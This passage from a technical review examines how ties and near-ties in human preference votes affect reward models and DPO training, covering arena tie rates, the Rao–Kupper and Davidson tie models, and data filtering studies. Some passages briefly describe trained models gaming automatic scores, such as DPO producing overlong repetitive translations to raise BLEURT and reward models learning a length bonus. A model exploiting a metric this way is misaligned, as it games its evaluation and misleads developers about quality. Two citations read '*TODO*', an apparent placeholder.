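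Published datasets record ties and "both bad" votes separately. LMArena (2025), in a release of about 140,000 conversations, stores them as "tie" and "both_bad". Analysts then decide how to score each one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* scores a tie as 0.5 but "both bad" as 0, the same as a loss.

The range of pairs probably matters too. The median pair in Lee's main analysis split 82 to 18, so the sample included many lopsided contests. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains that the site concentrates votes on models of similar strength because they take more votes to tell apart. A large collection of battles may therefore contain few mismatches severe enough to reduce draws. This would fit the small drop in draws that Tang and colleagues saw at the largest rating differences.

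### Similar answers

Some ties reflect how alike the answers are. Bakshi and colleagues sorted 1.8 million votes by how the two models were related. Ties made up 44% of votes between versions of the same model and 43% between different sizes of one generation, compared with 35% between unrelated models. Related models also tend to have close scores, but most of the difference in tie rates remained among pairs with similar score gaps. Pairs of models that worded their answers more similarly had more ties, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.43.

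When users did pick a winner between two versions of a model, they were more decisive than the scores predicted, by a factor of 1.37 in log-odds. If the scores give the newer version a 70% chance of winning, this factor raises it to 76%. The factor was smaller, about 1.2, when the analysis kept all ties instead of dropping them. A high tie rate can therefore occur alongside a clear preference in the remaining votes. Users may have no preference between near-identical answers on most prompts, yet notice at once when one contains a mistake.

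This complicates Lee's correlation, because if closely matched pairs are often related models, some of their extra ties may come from similar wording instead of equal quality. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) also found that score gaps were not enough to explain ties. On 1.37 million comparisons, standard statistical models with a single setting for ties had errors above 10% on tie outcomes. Letting that setting vary between pairs reduced the error about a hundredfold. However, the version illustrated in the paper has 2,580 tie parameters for 3,455 pairs of chatbots, so its close fit is unsurprising.

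The most plausible reading is that closely matched models do tie more often, but the prompt, the wording of the answers and the user's standards hide this in most battles. Running both analyses on the same votes, with the two buttons counted separately, would show whether the results still disagree.

### Equal models, unequal responses

Two models can have the same rating even though they almost never give equally good answers. Suppose one is better at recipes and the other at code, and each wins 90% of the votes in its specialty. If half the prompts are about each subject, the overall vote is split 50 to 50, although nearly every comparison has a clear favorite. The egg question is the reverse case, in which unequal models give equally good answers.

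Arena votes can't show how common the first situation is, because they almost never include two judgments of the same models on the same prompt. Among Lee's well-sampled pairs, more than 99.9% of prompts had a single vote. Lee reports that preferences varied between prompts and not at all within them, but a single vote per prompt can't show any variation within it. MT-Bench is more informative because several people judged the same fixed set of questions. Its variance was 0.066 between prompts and 0.015 within them. This suggests that the winner depends on the question, although both figures are rough because each question had few judgments.

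How a developer should treat a tie depends on whether they are rating models or individual responses. A leaderboard gives each model one rating for all prompts, so a draw on an easy question is poor evidence that the two models' ratings should move closer together. A reward model scores individual responses, so two equally good answers should get equal scores, even if the models that wrote them are very different. The case for ignoring draws in leaderboards therefore doesn't automatically extend to training on preference pairs, where the value of ties depends on how reliable the labels are.

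### Agreement between annotators

People can agree almost perfectly on whether two answers are equivalent when there is an objective test. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), two annotators compared 50 pairs of answers to questions from FinQA, a set of financial calculations. They agreed in all 50 cases on whether the final answers were equivalent, and in 49 on which response, if either, was preferable. Agreement this high would be easy to reach, though, if nearly all the pairs were equivalent.

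Agreement is lower when the judgment is less clear-cut. For 400 pairs of replies in conversations about dementia care, *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 among three raters choosing among three labels. Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

A kappa of this kind covers all the labels together, so it can seem acceptably high even if nobody agrees about ties. Suppose two annotators judge 200 pairs and name the same winner in 140, with each side winning 70. Each annotator calls 30 of the other 60 pairs ties, but never the same ones. Overall agreement is still 70%, and the two-person version of kappa is 0.51. To find out whether ties are reliable, a developer needs to know how often a second annotator also chooses "tie" when the first one does.

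Annotators also differ in how readily they call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Those who called ties more often agreed less with the group's consensus, and the study takes this as a sign that overusing ties hides real differences in quality. These annotators might also have been applying a stricter standard for calling something better, as one of Cattell and Fullerton's observers did in some trials.

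The tie rate depends on the question as well. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) describes 13,952 human comparisons of arguments on each of three qualities. Ties made up 14.4% of the verdicts on logic, 15.6% on dialectic and 17.6% on rhetoric. Two arguments can be equally logical without being equally persuasive, so a tie on one quality doesn't show that the arguments are equal overall.

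### Ties that nobody chose

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) conclude in *BayesJudge* that experts and crowd workers interpret the tie option similarly, and their data appear to support this. For 1,000 pairs of news summaries from the SummEval dataset, labelled by three experts and five crowd workers, ties made up 15.9% of the experts' labels and 13.9% of the crowd workers'.

But neither group had a tie option. SummEval's annotators rated each summary separately from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Zhang and colleagues averaged each person's four ratings and recorded a tie when two summaries had equal averages. A summary rated 5, 3, 4 and 4 therefore ties with one rated 4 on everything, even though the annotator rated the first more coherent and the second more consistent.

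The number of ties also depends on the scale. An average of four such ratings can take only 17 values, a quarter of a point apart. If someone's averages were spread evenly over seven of those values, two unrelated summaries would tie one time in seven, or 14%, which is close to the rates for both groups. The same problem arises when a language model assigns the scores. In UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 scored, *TODO* counts the 17% of pairs with identical scores as ties.

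Even if experts and crowd workers tied at similar rates, they might not tie on the same pairs. The rest of the SummEval data suggests that they judge quality differently. Zhang and colleagues' method, using only other people's labels, predicted a crowd worker's label correctly 68.9% of the time but an expert's only 43.7% of the time. To test whether the groups use ties alike, researchers would need to give both a tie button and check whether they press it for the same pairs.

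## How can a preference model give ties a probability?

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two responses' chances of winning add up to 1, so a tie has zero probability. Counting each tie label as half a win for each response lets the model use these labels, but it still doesn't predict how often ties will occur. In 1967, Rao and Kupper published a model that gives ties their own probability, and Davidson published another in 1970. In 2024, three research groups used these models to train language models.

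### A threshold of perception

Rao and Kupper started with the difference a judge perceives between two responses. If response A's true reward exceeds response B's by g, the judge perceives g plus random noise from the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve close to the normal one. If the judge picks A whenever the perceived difference is above zero, A wins with probability σ(g). This is the Bradley–Terry model again. Bradley (1982) also writes it in terms of the logistic distribution in *Paired Comparisons*.

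Rao and Kupper observed that some judges "may not be able to express any real preference" when a difference is too small for them to perceive. They therefore added a threshold, α. The judge names A only if the perceived difference is above α, names B only if it is below −α, and otherwise declares a tie:

P(A wins) = σ(g − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−g − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

*A Bayesian Look at the Rao-Kupper Model for Paired Comparisons* (2013) interprets the threshold as a judge's inability to tell two items apart. The Rao-Kupper model is the same as the indecision model from perception research with its two cut-offs placed evenly around zero, except that the noise has a different shape. Without any noise, it becomes Luce's semiorder. Adding more thresholds would allow graded answers such as "slightly better" and "much better".

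A larger α makes ties more likely. When two responses are equally good, each wins with probability σ(−α). If such pairs tie half the time, each response wins a quarter of the time, so α is log 3, or about 1.10. This threshold equals one just-noticeable difference by the usual convention, because 75% of forced-choice judgments favor the better response when the gap is 1.10.

### A condition on choice

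Davidson's model starts from the choice axiom, which Luce published in 1959, and makes no assumption about perception. Under the axiom, the ratio of the chances of choosing two options does not depend on what else is available. If diners order soup twice as often as salad, adding a pie to the menu may take orders from both, but diners should still order soup twice as often as salad.

Under Bradley–Terry, response A wins e^g times as often as response B, where g is A's score minus B's. If annotators can also declare a tie, they will name fewer winners, but A should still win e^g times as often as B.

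This fixes the ratio of wins to losses but not the number of ties. Davidson added the condition that the chance of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, meaning the square root of their product. Together, the two conditions give

A wins : tie : B wins = e^(g/2) : δ : e^(−g/2)

Dividing each term by the sum of all three turns it into a probability. A larger δ makes ties more common. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) gives the probability of a tie between two equal items as δ/(2 + δ), so they tie half the time when δ is 2.

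Firth and colleagues also explain that the model fits each item's strength to its number of wins plus half its number of ties. If every item meets every other item equally often, the resulting ranking matches a league table that awards two points for a win and one for a tie, whatever the value of δ. Under Davidson's model, counting a tie as half a win therefore puts the items in the right order in a balanced tournament, but it does not give the right distances between them.

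When δ is 2, the connection is closer still. The three probabilities simplify to

P(A wins) = σ(g/2)²

P(tie) = 2 σ(g/2) σ(−g/2)

P(B wins) = σ(−g/2)²

These are the results of two independent Bradley–Terry contests, each at half the true gap, with a tie whenever each response wins one. Fitting this version of Davidson's model therefore gives the same gaps as fitting Bradley–Terry with each tie counted as half a win for each response, then doubling every gap.

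### The same gap under both models

Suppose the egg response with the peeling tip has a reward 1 higher than the other response, and both models assign a tie probability of one half to responses with equal rewards.

| Gap | Model | Better response wins | Tie | Worse response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | Rao–Kupper | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.109 |
| 1 | Davidson | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.143 |
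| 3 | Rao–Kupper | 0.870 | 0.114 | 0.016 |
| 3 | Davidson | 0.668 | 0.298 | 0.033 |

At a gap of 1, the better response wins 2.72 times as often as the worse one under Bradley–Terry. Davidson's model keeps this ratio, while Rao and Kupper's raises it to 4.35. Rao and Kupper's threshold turns every faint impression into a tie, and wrong judgments usually come from faint impressions. The threshold therefore turns 59% of the wrong answers in a forced choice into ties, but only 35% of the right ones. Davidson's model turns 47% of each into ties.

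A developer could test this by showing the same pairs to annotators with and without a tie option. In a forced choice, 73% would choose the peeling tip. With a tie option, Rao and Kupper's model predicts that 81% of those who name a winner will choose it, whereas Davidson's still predicts 73%. More votes on one pair with a tie option would not distinguish the models, because both can fit any split between wins, ties and losses. For example, the Davidson figures for a gap of 1 also fit the Rao–Kupper model exactly, with a gap of 0.67 and a threshold of 1.13.

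The choice of model matters even to developers who train with plain Bradley–Terry. If the true gap is 1, the gap they recover depends on what they do with ties and on why annotators declared them.

| What the developer does with ties | Recovered gap if Rao–Kupper is true | Recovered gap if Davidson is true |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes them | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Counts them as half a win each | 0.77 | 0.50 |

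Deleting ties doesn't distort the estimated gap between two responses if Davidson's model is correct, but it overstates the gap if Rao and Kupper's model is correct.

Both models also predict that the tie rate falls slowly as the gap between the items grows. If equal items tie 35% of the time, then for a pair whose non-tied votes split 75 to 25, Davidson's model predicts ties in 32% of comparisons and Rao and Kupper's in 30%. The nearly flat draw rate that Tang and colleagues found in arena battles is therefore compatible with either model, even though both predict that ties are most common between equal items.

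### Ties settled by coin toss

Most preference datasets come from forced choices, in which annotators cannot declare a tie. For such datasets, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that annotators follow the Rao–Kupper model and that anyone who would have declared a tie picks either option with equal probability.

In the egg example, the 41.5% of judgments that would have been ties split evenly, so the peeling tip wins 47.5% + 20.8% = 68.3% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model reads a 68.3% vote as a gap of 0.77. Liu and colleagues derive the general result, with ν standing for e^α:

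learned gap = g + log[ (2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−g)) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^(−g)) ]

With ν = 3 and g = 1, the fraction is 9.68/12.21 and its logarithm is −0.23, which again gives 0.77. The error never exceeds log((1 + ν²)/2ν), or 0.51 in this example. Relative to the true gap, the error is largest for near-ties. A gap of 3 shrinks by 15%, to 2.54, while a gap close to zero shrinks by 25%.

Small gaps shrink much less when ties are rare. If equal responses tie with probability t, the formula multiplies small gaps by about 1 − t², so a 20% tie rate between equal responses would shrink them by only 4%. Under Davidson's model the factor is 1 − t, and the same tie rate would shrink them by 20%.

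The result also assumes that a reward model can reproduce the learned gap for every pair, which may be impossible when a prompt has more than two responses. If three responses are spaced one unit apart, the formula gives a gap of 0.77 for each neighboring pair and 1.61 for the outer pair. But a reward model gives each response a single score, so the outer gap must equal the sum of the other two, which is 1.54. Training would therefore produce scores that only approximate the formula's gaps.

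A more serious doubt concerns the assumption that annotators toss a coin when unsure. Peirce, like Cattell's observers, guessed correctly about 62% of the time when unsure. Suppose that annotators also follow even the faintest impression when they have to choose. At a gap of 1, the better response then wins 61.6% of the would-be ties and 73.1% of all votes, and Bradley–Terry recovers a gap of exactly 1. The bias therefore arises only if people ignore their weak impressions.

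Liu and colleagues propose a correction for existing datasets. At each training step, the procedure treats the reward model's current gap as the biased one, solves the formula for the true gap, and puts that larger number into the Bradley–Terry loss. As described, this seems to work in the wrong direction. With a 68.3% vote, the loss is lowest when its input is 0.77. The reward model's own gap is then about 0.58, which is further from the true value of 1 than the uncorrected gap of 0.77.

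The procedure still improved results in tests on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of over 160,000 comparisons. One test used DPO on a very small language model, with 160 million parameters, and measured how often it ranked held-out pairs correctly. Accuracy rose from 53.3% without the correction to 60.4% with ν = 5. Excluding ties and refusals, a model with 2.8 billion parameters trained with the correction beat its DPO counterpart in 55.8% of comparisons when Llama 3 was the judge and in 53.7% when Qwen2 was.

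These gains probably do not come from recovering hidden ties. With ν = 5, two-thirds of equal pairs would tie, and so would 19% of pairs with a gap of 3. But when Liu and colleagues asked the same two judges which pairs in HH-RLHF were equally good, Llama chose 847 and Qwen 3,553, or about 0.5% and 2% of the data. The correction may instead help by restraining training, since it makes the learned gaps smaller.

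They also trained on those machine-labelled ties directly, using the Rao–Kupper probabilities in DPO. The more ties the training data contained, the more often the tie-aware model beat plain DPO, and its advantage was greatest when the data contained only ties. In DPO every gap starts at zero, because the model in training begins as a copy of the starting model. A tie label trains the model towards a gap of zero, so training only on ties should leave the tie-aware model unchanged. The all-ties result therefore suggests only that the starting model was better than one that DPO had trained to prefer one of two equally good responses.

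### Adding ties to DPO

Chen and colleagues ran a fuller set of experiments with both models. For clear pairs, they replaced σ(g) in the DPO loss with the probability of a win, and for tied pairs, they replaced it with the probability of a tie. They assumed that equal responses tie half the time, as in the egg example.

The slope of the loss determines how strongly each training step pushes on the gap between two tied responses. Suppose the model has already learned a gap of 1. If the leading response is labelled the winner, plain DPO widens the gap with a strength of 0.27. With a tie label, the Rao–Kupper loss pushes the gap back towards zero with a strength of 0.37, and the Davidson loss with a strength of 0.12. Neither tie loss pushes at a gap of zero, so tie labels have no effect at the start of training and begin to act only after the clear pairs have moved the model.

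#### How the pairs were built

Human tie labels were scarce, so Chen and colleagues made their own tied pairs. For translation, they had a language model produce 32 versions of each source sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a human one. They used the best and worst versions as a clear pair and the two different versions with the closest scores as a tied pair, in which they recorded the higher-scoring version as the winner. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and about 800 of each for French to English.

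For summarisation, they used the Reddit comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They trained a model on all of them with DPO, then treated the pair of summaries with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as tied. This gave about 14,000 tied pairs, or 15% of the data.

A reward gap from DPO is a questionable way to find ties, so the method was checked by swapping the winner and loser in every tied pair. If the summaries were truly equal, the swap should make no difference. According to an automatic judge called PairRM, the model trained on the original labels beat human-written summaries 58.6% of the time, and the model trained on the swapped labels beat them 60.9% of the time. With only 256 test summaries, a 2.3-point difference could easily be chance, so the check supports the selection method.

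#### What the ties did

Each experiment compared performance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far training has moved the model from its starting point. Low divergence is better because a model that moves too far can exploit flaws in the scoring. In one run on Chinese, plain DPO reached the highest BLEURT score by producing repetitive translations three times as long as they should have been. The table leaves out that run. It lists each method's best score, with the lowest divergence at which the method reached that score in brackets.

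| Training | Chinese to English, BLEURT | French to English, BLEURT | Summaries, % wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 (29.0) | 76.5 (10.7) | 71.5 (57.1) |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 (18.2) | 76.4 (8.5) | 69.5 (70.7) |
| Rao–Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 (11.7) | 76.6 (13.3) | 68.0 (12.5) |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 (13.3) | 76.6 (10.3) | 71.5 (54.1) |

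Adding tied pairs to plain DPO lowered the best score on every task, though only slightly for French. It also usually kept the model closer to its starting point. On Chinese, with β at 0.7, the divergence fell from 44.1 to 13.3 while the BLEURT score fell from 66.7 to 66.4.

Tied pairs have this regularising effect because, if two responses should each win half the time, the ideal model should keep the ratio of their probabilities as it was before training. Plain DPO treats one response in each tied pair as the winner, but these winners follow no consistent pattern, so the model can't learn much from them. During training, the gaps on clear pairs grew less than they had without ties, and the gaps on tied pairs hardly grew.

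The two tie-aware losses kept most of this reduction in divergence without the drop in performance. On Chinese, both matched the best score of plain DPO at less than half the divergence. But Chen and colleagues stopped raising β for plain DPO at 1.55, before its score had begun to fall, so a higher setting might have narrowed the difference. On summaries, the Davidson loss won 67.2% of comparisons at a divergence of 9.9, against 63.7% for plain DPO trained on clear pairs at almost the same divergence. The difference is only nine summaries out of 256, but similar gains appeared at several settings, so chance is unlikely to explain them all.

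The reward gaps on new pairs show a larger contrast. Chen and colleagues tested the Chinese models on 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs kept out of training. These are the average gaps with β at 0.1, followed by their standard deviations.

| Training | Gap on clear pairs | Gap on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
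| Rao–Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

Deleting ties from the training data did not make the model indifferent between equally good translations. Its gaps on tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, and a gap of 5 already corresponds to a 99.3% chance of winning, so the model strongly preferred one of the two translations in most tied pairs. The average gap on tied pairs is close to zero in every row, but for the model trained only on clear pairs, this is because strong preferences in opposite directions canceled out across the dataset.

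Tie-aware training also made the models better at telling ties from clear preferences. The Rao–Kupper formulas, applied to a model trained only on clear pairs, correctly classified 87.1% of the new clear pairs and 33.1% of the new ties. For a model trained with the Rao–Kupper loss, the figures were 74.5% and 71.7%.

#### How far the results reach

Chen and colleagues could have trained nearly the same models without Davidson's method by keeping Bradley–Terry, halving β, and counting each tie as half a win for each response, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. When equal responses tie half the time, Davidson's loss for a clear pair is exactly twice the ordinary DPO loss at half the β. For a tied pair, it is twice the loss with a target of one half for each response, apart from a constant. The factor of two makes little difference because the optimiser they used rescales each training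 step. The important change was marking the tied pairs as ties, since plain DPO had received them as wins.

The French results are also weaker than the BLEURT scores suggest. At its best BLEURT score, the Rao–Kupper model produced translations 1.2 times the length of the human ones. It scored 31.4 on BLEU, which counts overlapping words and phrases, compared with 38.9 for plain DPO on clear pairs. With β at 1.0, its translations were 1.5 times as long as the human ones and scored below those of the untrained model on COMET, another automatic measure. The training pairs had also been chosen using BLEURT, so a model could raise its BLEURT score by learning the measure's weaknesses. The Chinese results do not have this problem, perhaps because there were twenty times as many training pairs.

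The way the translation pairs were chosen probably also made the task easier. For each sentence, the data included only the pair with the largest difference in quality and the pair with the smallest. Human annotators would also see many pairs with moderate differences, which some would call ties and others would not.

### Varying the share of ties

*TODO* describes a method of the same name that also puts the Rao–Kupper model into DPO. Its developers trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties. They counted a pair as a tie if both responses had the same GPT-4 score. For the main experiments, they set α to 0.5, which gives two equally good responses a 24% probability of tying.

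The table gives the scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers to open-ended questions out of 10.

| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO did better than DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, but ties do not explain most of this advantage. On Mistral, TODO's score fell steadily as the share of ties rose, and its advantage over DPO was largest with no ties. Without ties, TODO differs from DPO only in subtracting α from the gap, which amounts to a fixed loss margin of 0.5. Adding ties raised the score only on Llama 3, from 6.74 without ties to 6.91 with 20% ties, and with 30% ties the score fell below 6.74.

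Results on RewardBench, which tests how often a model ranks the better of two responses higher, follow a similar pattern. With no ties in the training data, TODO raised Mistral's average from 71.0% to 73.6% and Llama's from 75.0% to 76.0%. More than 90% of each increase came from one of the five categories, made up of older preference datasets. Adding 10% ties raised Llama's average to 76.8% but Mistral's only to 73.7%.

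The developers also used people's votes from Chatbot Arena, and 17% of the pairs in their sample were ties. Of the three groups, only they trained on ties that people had declared. Adding these ties to the training data raised TODO's accuracy on 1,500 test pairs from 76.8% to 78.5%, while DPO's fell from 77.5% to 76.3%. Each figure has a sampling error of about one percentage point, so this is modest evidence that the tie labels helped.

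That result used a threshold of 0.1. With the threshold of 0.5 used in the main experiments, including the ties raised accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.9%. At 0.8, training broke down on the UltraFeedback data without ties, even though Chen and colleagues had trained successfully with a threshold of 1.10. This is probably because the two groups used very different values of β, which scales the gaps in DPO. TODO set β to 0.01, so training would have to multiply the winner's probability relative to the loser's by e^80 to reach a gap of 0.8. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.5 in some runs, and at that value a factor of 9 is enough to reach a gap of 1.10.

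None of the three groups estimated the threshold from how often annotators declare ties. Chen and colleagues assumed that equal responses tie half the time, Liu and colleagues tried several values, and the TODO paper looked for a value that kept both parts of the loss small at the start of training. The threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the arena votes, α = 0.1, is too low to describe the voters realistically. It limits the chance of a tie to 5%, even for identical responses, yet voters declared ties in 17% of the pairs. In these experiments α is a training setting, like β, and its value is weak evidence of the voters' indifference threshold.

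## What happens when near-ties are trained on as clear preferences?

Under a forced choice, a near-tie enters the training data as an ordinary win, often for the worse response. Suppose annotators label 1,000 pairs once each. The better response's true reward is 0.1 higher in 300 pairs and 2 higher in the other 700. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators choose the worse response in about 142 of the near-ties (47.5%) and 83 of the clear pairs (11.9%). The near-ties are 30% of the data but produce 63% of the labels that favor the worse response.

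The Bradley–Terry model allows for such labels, so with enough judgments of each pair it would still recover the true gaps of 0.1 and 2. Ranking a near-tie backwards is also a small error, since the worse response is only 0.1 worse. Any harm depends on how strongly these labels influence training and whether the errors follow a pattern.

### How hard each label pulls

The learned gap g is the reward model's score for the labelled winner minus its score for the labelled loser. The derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to g is −σ(−g), so in each training step a label pushes g upwards with strength σ(−g).

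| Learned gap | Strength of the pull |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.88 |

Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a pair with a learned reward gap of 0.1 produces a gradient on that gap about four times as large as a pair with a gap of 2. Only pairs that the model ranks opposite to their label produce larger gradients than near-ties, and these include mislabeled pairs.

At the start of training, the model predicts a gap close to zero for every pair, so every label in the example pulls with a strength of about 0.5. The near-ties' pulls almost cancel, leaving a net pull of about 7.5 towards the better responses, compared with 267 from the clear pairs. Once the model has learned the true gaps, the pulls within each group cancel on average, and the clear pairs pull so weakly that the near-ties account for half of the remaining noise.

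With only one label per pair, a large network can lower the loss further by memorising individual pairs. Memorising near-ties can lower it the most, because their loss is still high.

### Errors with and without a pattern

Suppose the reward model scores quality perfectly but can also learn a bonus for length, which is unrelated to quality in these 1,000 pairs. If annotators choose at random on near-ties, the learned bonus will usually lie within about 0.08 of zero. With a hundred times as much data, it will usually lie within 0.008. But if annotators choose the longer response in 70% of near-ties, the model learns a bonus of about 0.4, and more data won't remove it.

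A length bonus of 0.4 is too small to reverse a quality gap of 2, but it outweighs a gap of 0.1, so the reward model now ranks every near-tie by length. A language model trained on these scores can then get the bonus on any prompt by writing more. Length here is a spurious feature, a property that correlates with being preferred in the training data but doesn't make a response better. Such features enter easily through near-ties, because quality has little influence on the vote and habit can decide it.

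Random errors have a milder effect, which *Less is More* (2025) calls "parameter shrinkage". If one label in ten is reversed at random, a true gap of 2 shrinks to a learned gap of 1.4, but the better response still scores higher. Labeling near-ties by coin toss shrinks gaps in a similar way. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that adding tied pairs to plain DPO lowered its best scores and usually kept the model closer to its starting point. *Less is More* recommends training on pairs with large gaps, and it combines several estimates of each gap because noise in a single reward model can reverse a preference.

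### Leaving out small gaps

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, changing the order of the data each time. For each pair, they averaged the ten score gaps between the labelled winner and loser. About a quarter of the pairs had a negative average, which means the models, on average, still scored the labelled loser higher after training on the label. One pair with an average gap of 0.003 came from a user who wanted help with an outdoor running routine. In the labelled winner, the assistant asked what kind of running the user was interested in, and in the loser, it asked what kind of program the user was looking for.

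As a check, GPT-4 relabelled pairs kept out of training. It agreed with the human label in 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest gaps, 54.4% of pairs with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps.

Wang and colleagues then sorted the training pairs by gap, divided them into tenths, and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the two lowest tenths, where gaps were negative and the labels were probably wrong, did worse than guessing. Reversing those labels made the pairs useful for training. Models trained on the next two tenths, where gaps were around zero, were right about half the time, so the near-ties had taught them almost nothing. Because each model was trained on a single tenth, these results don't show how much near-ties would harm a model trained on a mixture.

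Training on the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps did not give the best results either. The training loss quickly fell to zero while the loss on other pairs rose, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the model was learning surface patterns. Softening the labels helped. With a target of 0.9 instead of 1, the loss is lowest when the two responses' scores differ by 2.2, and widening the gap further raises it.

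Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, also used HH-RLHF. They trained one reward model on all the pairs and ranked the pairs by the gap between the two responses' scores, regardless of which scored higher. They trained a second reward model on the pairs with the largest gaps, then trained language models against each reward model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the response labelled as preferred.

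| Language model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, using DPO | 66.8 | 62.2 | 73.6 |

The best large-gap subsets contained 40% to 60% of the data. Each subset column shows the best result from several subset sizes, which inflates both columns relative to the full dataset but doesn't bias the comparison between them. Large-gap subsets beat random subsets by 6 to 11 points, a difference too large and consistent to be chance.

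The theory behind the filter is less convincing. Lin and colleagues compare the loss from a single label with the average loss over many labels of the same pair. If annotators choose the better response with probability p and the learned gap is g, the two losses differ by (1 − p)g. To get an error for the whole dataset, they multiply the average of (1 − p)² by the average of g², and conclude that a high p makes the error small. This step generally requires p and g to vary independently, but under Bradley–Terry p is σ(g). The squared difference is then 0.002 for a gap of 0.1 and 0.057 for a gap of 2, so by this measure the near-ties cause less error than the clear pairs.

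Wider gaps between reward scores, rather than better ranking, may also explain part of the gain. The filtered reward models were hardly any more accurate on held-out pairs, but they gave the labelled winner a higher probability on average, which mostly reflects wider gaps. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model stays the same, doubling every gap has the same effect as halving the penalty. The language models may therefore have improved partly because the reward counted for more relative to the penalty. The DPO result is harder to explain this way, since DPO uses no separate reward model.

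When Lin and colleagues instead trained on the pairs with the smallest gaps, accuracy fell below 50%. Random labels would have given about 50%, so many of these pairs were probably labeled wrongly. A wrong label can itself produce a small gap. If the reward model would otherwise score response A higher but the label marks B as better, training on that label pulls the gap towards zero. Consistent with this, GPT-4 agreed with the original labels less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, and 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest.

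### Difficult pairs that are not close

Measuring each pair's difficulty with models that weren't trained on its label avoids this problem. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split a dataset in half, trained a DPO model on each half, and recorded each model's loss on the pairs in the other half. They did this for three different splits and classed pairs with a high average loss as difficult.

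Training on the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs beat training on all of them for four language models and two datasets. On UltraFeedback, it raised Llama 3 8B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.2% to 24.9% and Mistral 7B's from 15.1% to 27.1%, after adjusting for the judge's bias toward long responses. Presenting the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as going from easiest to hardest, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult ones.

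The most difficult pairs in this study are not near-ties, because the loss is 0.69 when the model favors neither response and rises higher only when it favors the labelled loser. Gao and colleagues also compared easy, medium and difficult pairs by the gap between GPT-4's scores for the two responses. The three groups overlapped heavily, so a pair could be difficult to learn even when GPT-4 had given its responses clearly different scores.

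In one pair of middling difficulty, the task was to add 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The preferred response gave the right total and the rejected one gave a wrong total. Anyone with a calculator could easily choose between them, but a small language model may not be able to tell which total is correct. Other pairs in this difficulty range required translation from Japanese into Filipino.

Gao and colleagues conclude that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity and are not mainly labelling errors, because performance still fell when they reversed the labels on the hardest 40%. But this test can't rule out labelling errors if the group mixes correct and incorrect labels. If half of the labels were wrong, reversing all of them would leave half wrong. Their examples suggest such a mixture, since two of the three hardest pairs they display appear to have the wrong winner. In one of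 these, the prompt asks whether a sentence follows from a text about World Cup tickets. The winning response talks about passports and never answers the question, while the losing response simply answers "Yes".

The evidence on model size is more direct. The best share of the data to keep was 64% for the Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for the one with 7 billion and 81% for the one with 14 billion. Larger models apparently learned from pairs that misled smaller ones. Wrong labels alone would not produce this pattern, because they are equally wrong for every model.

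Filtering also removed useful material. Mistral scored 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, before preference training. Its score fell to 30.4% after DPO on all pairs and to 14.5% after DPO on the easiest half. Keeping 60% of the pairs resulted in a score of 28.6%. Some of the loss occurred because the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the test did not accept.

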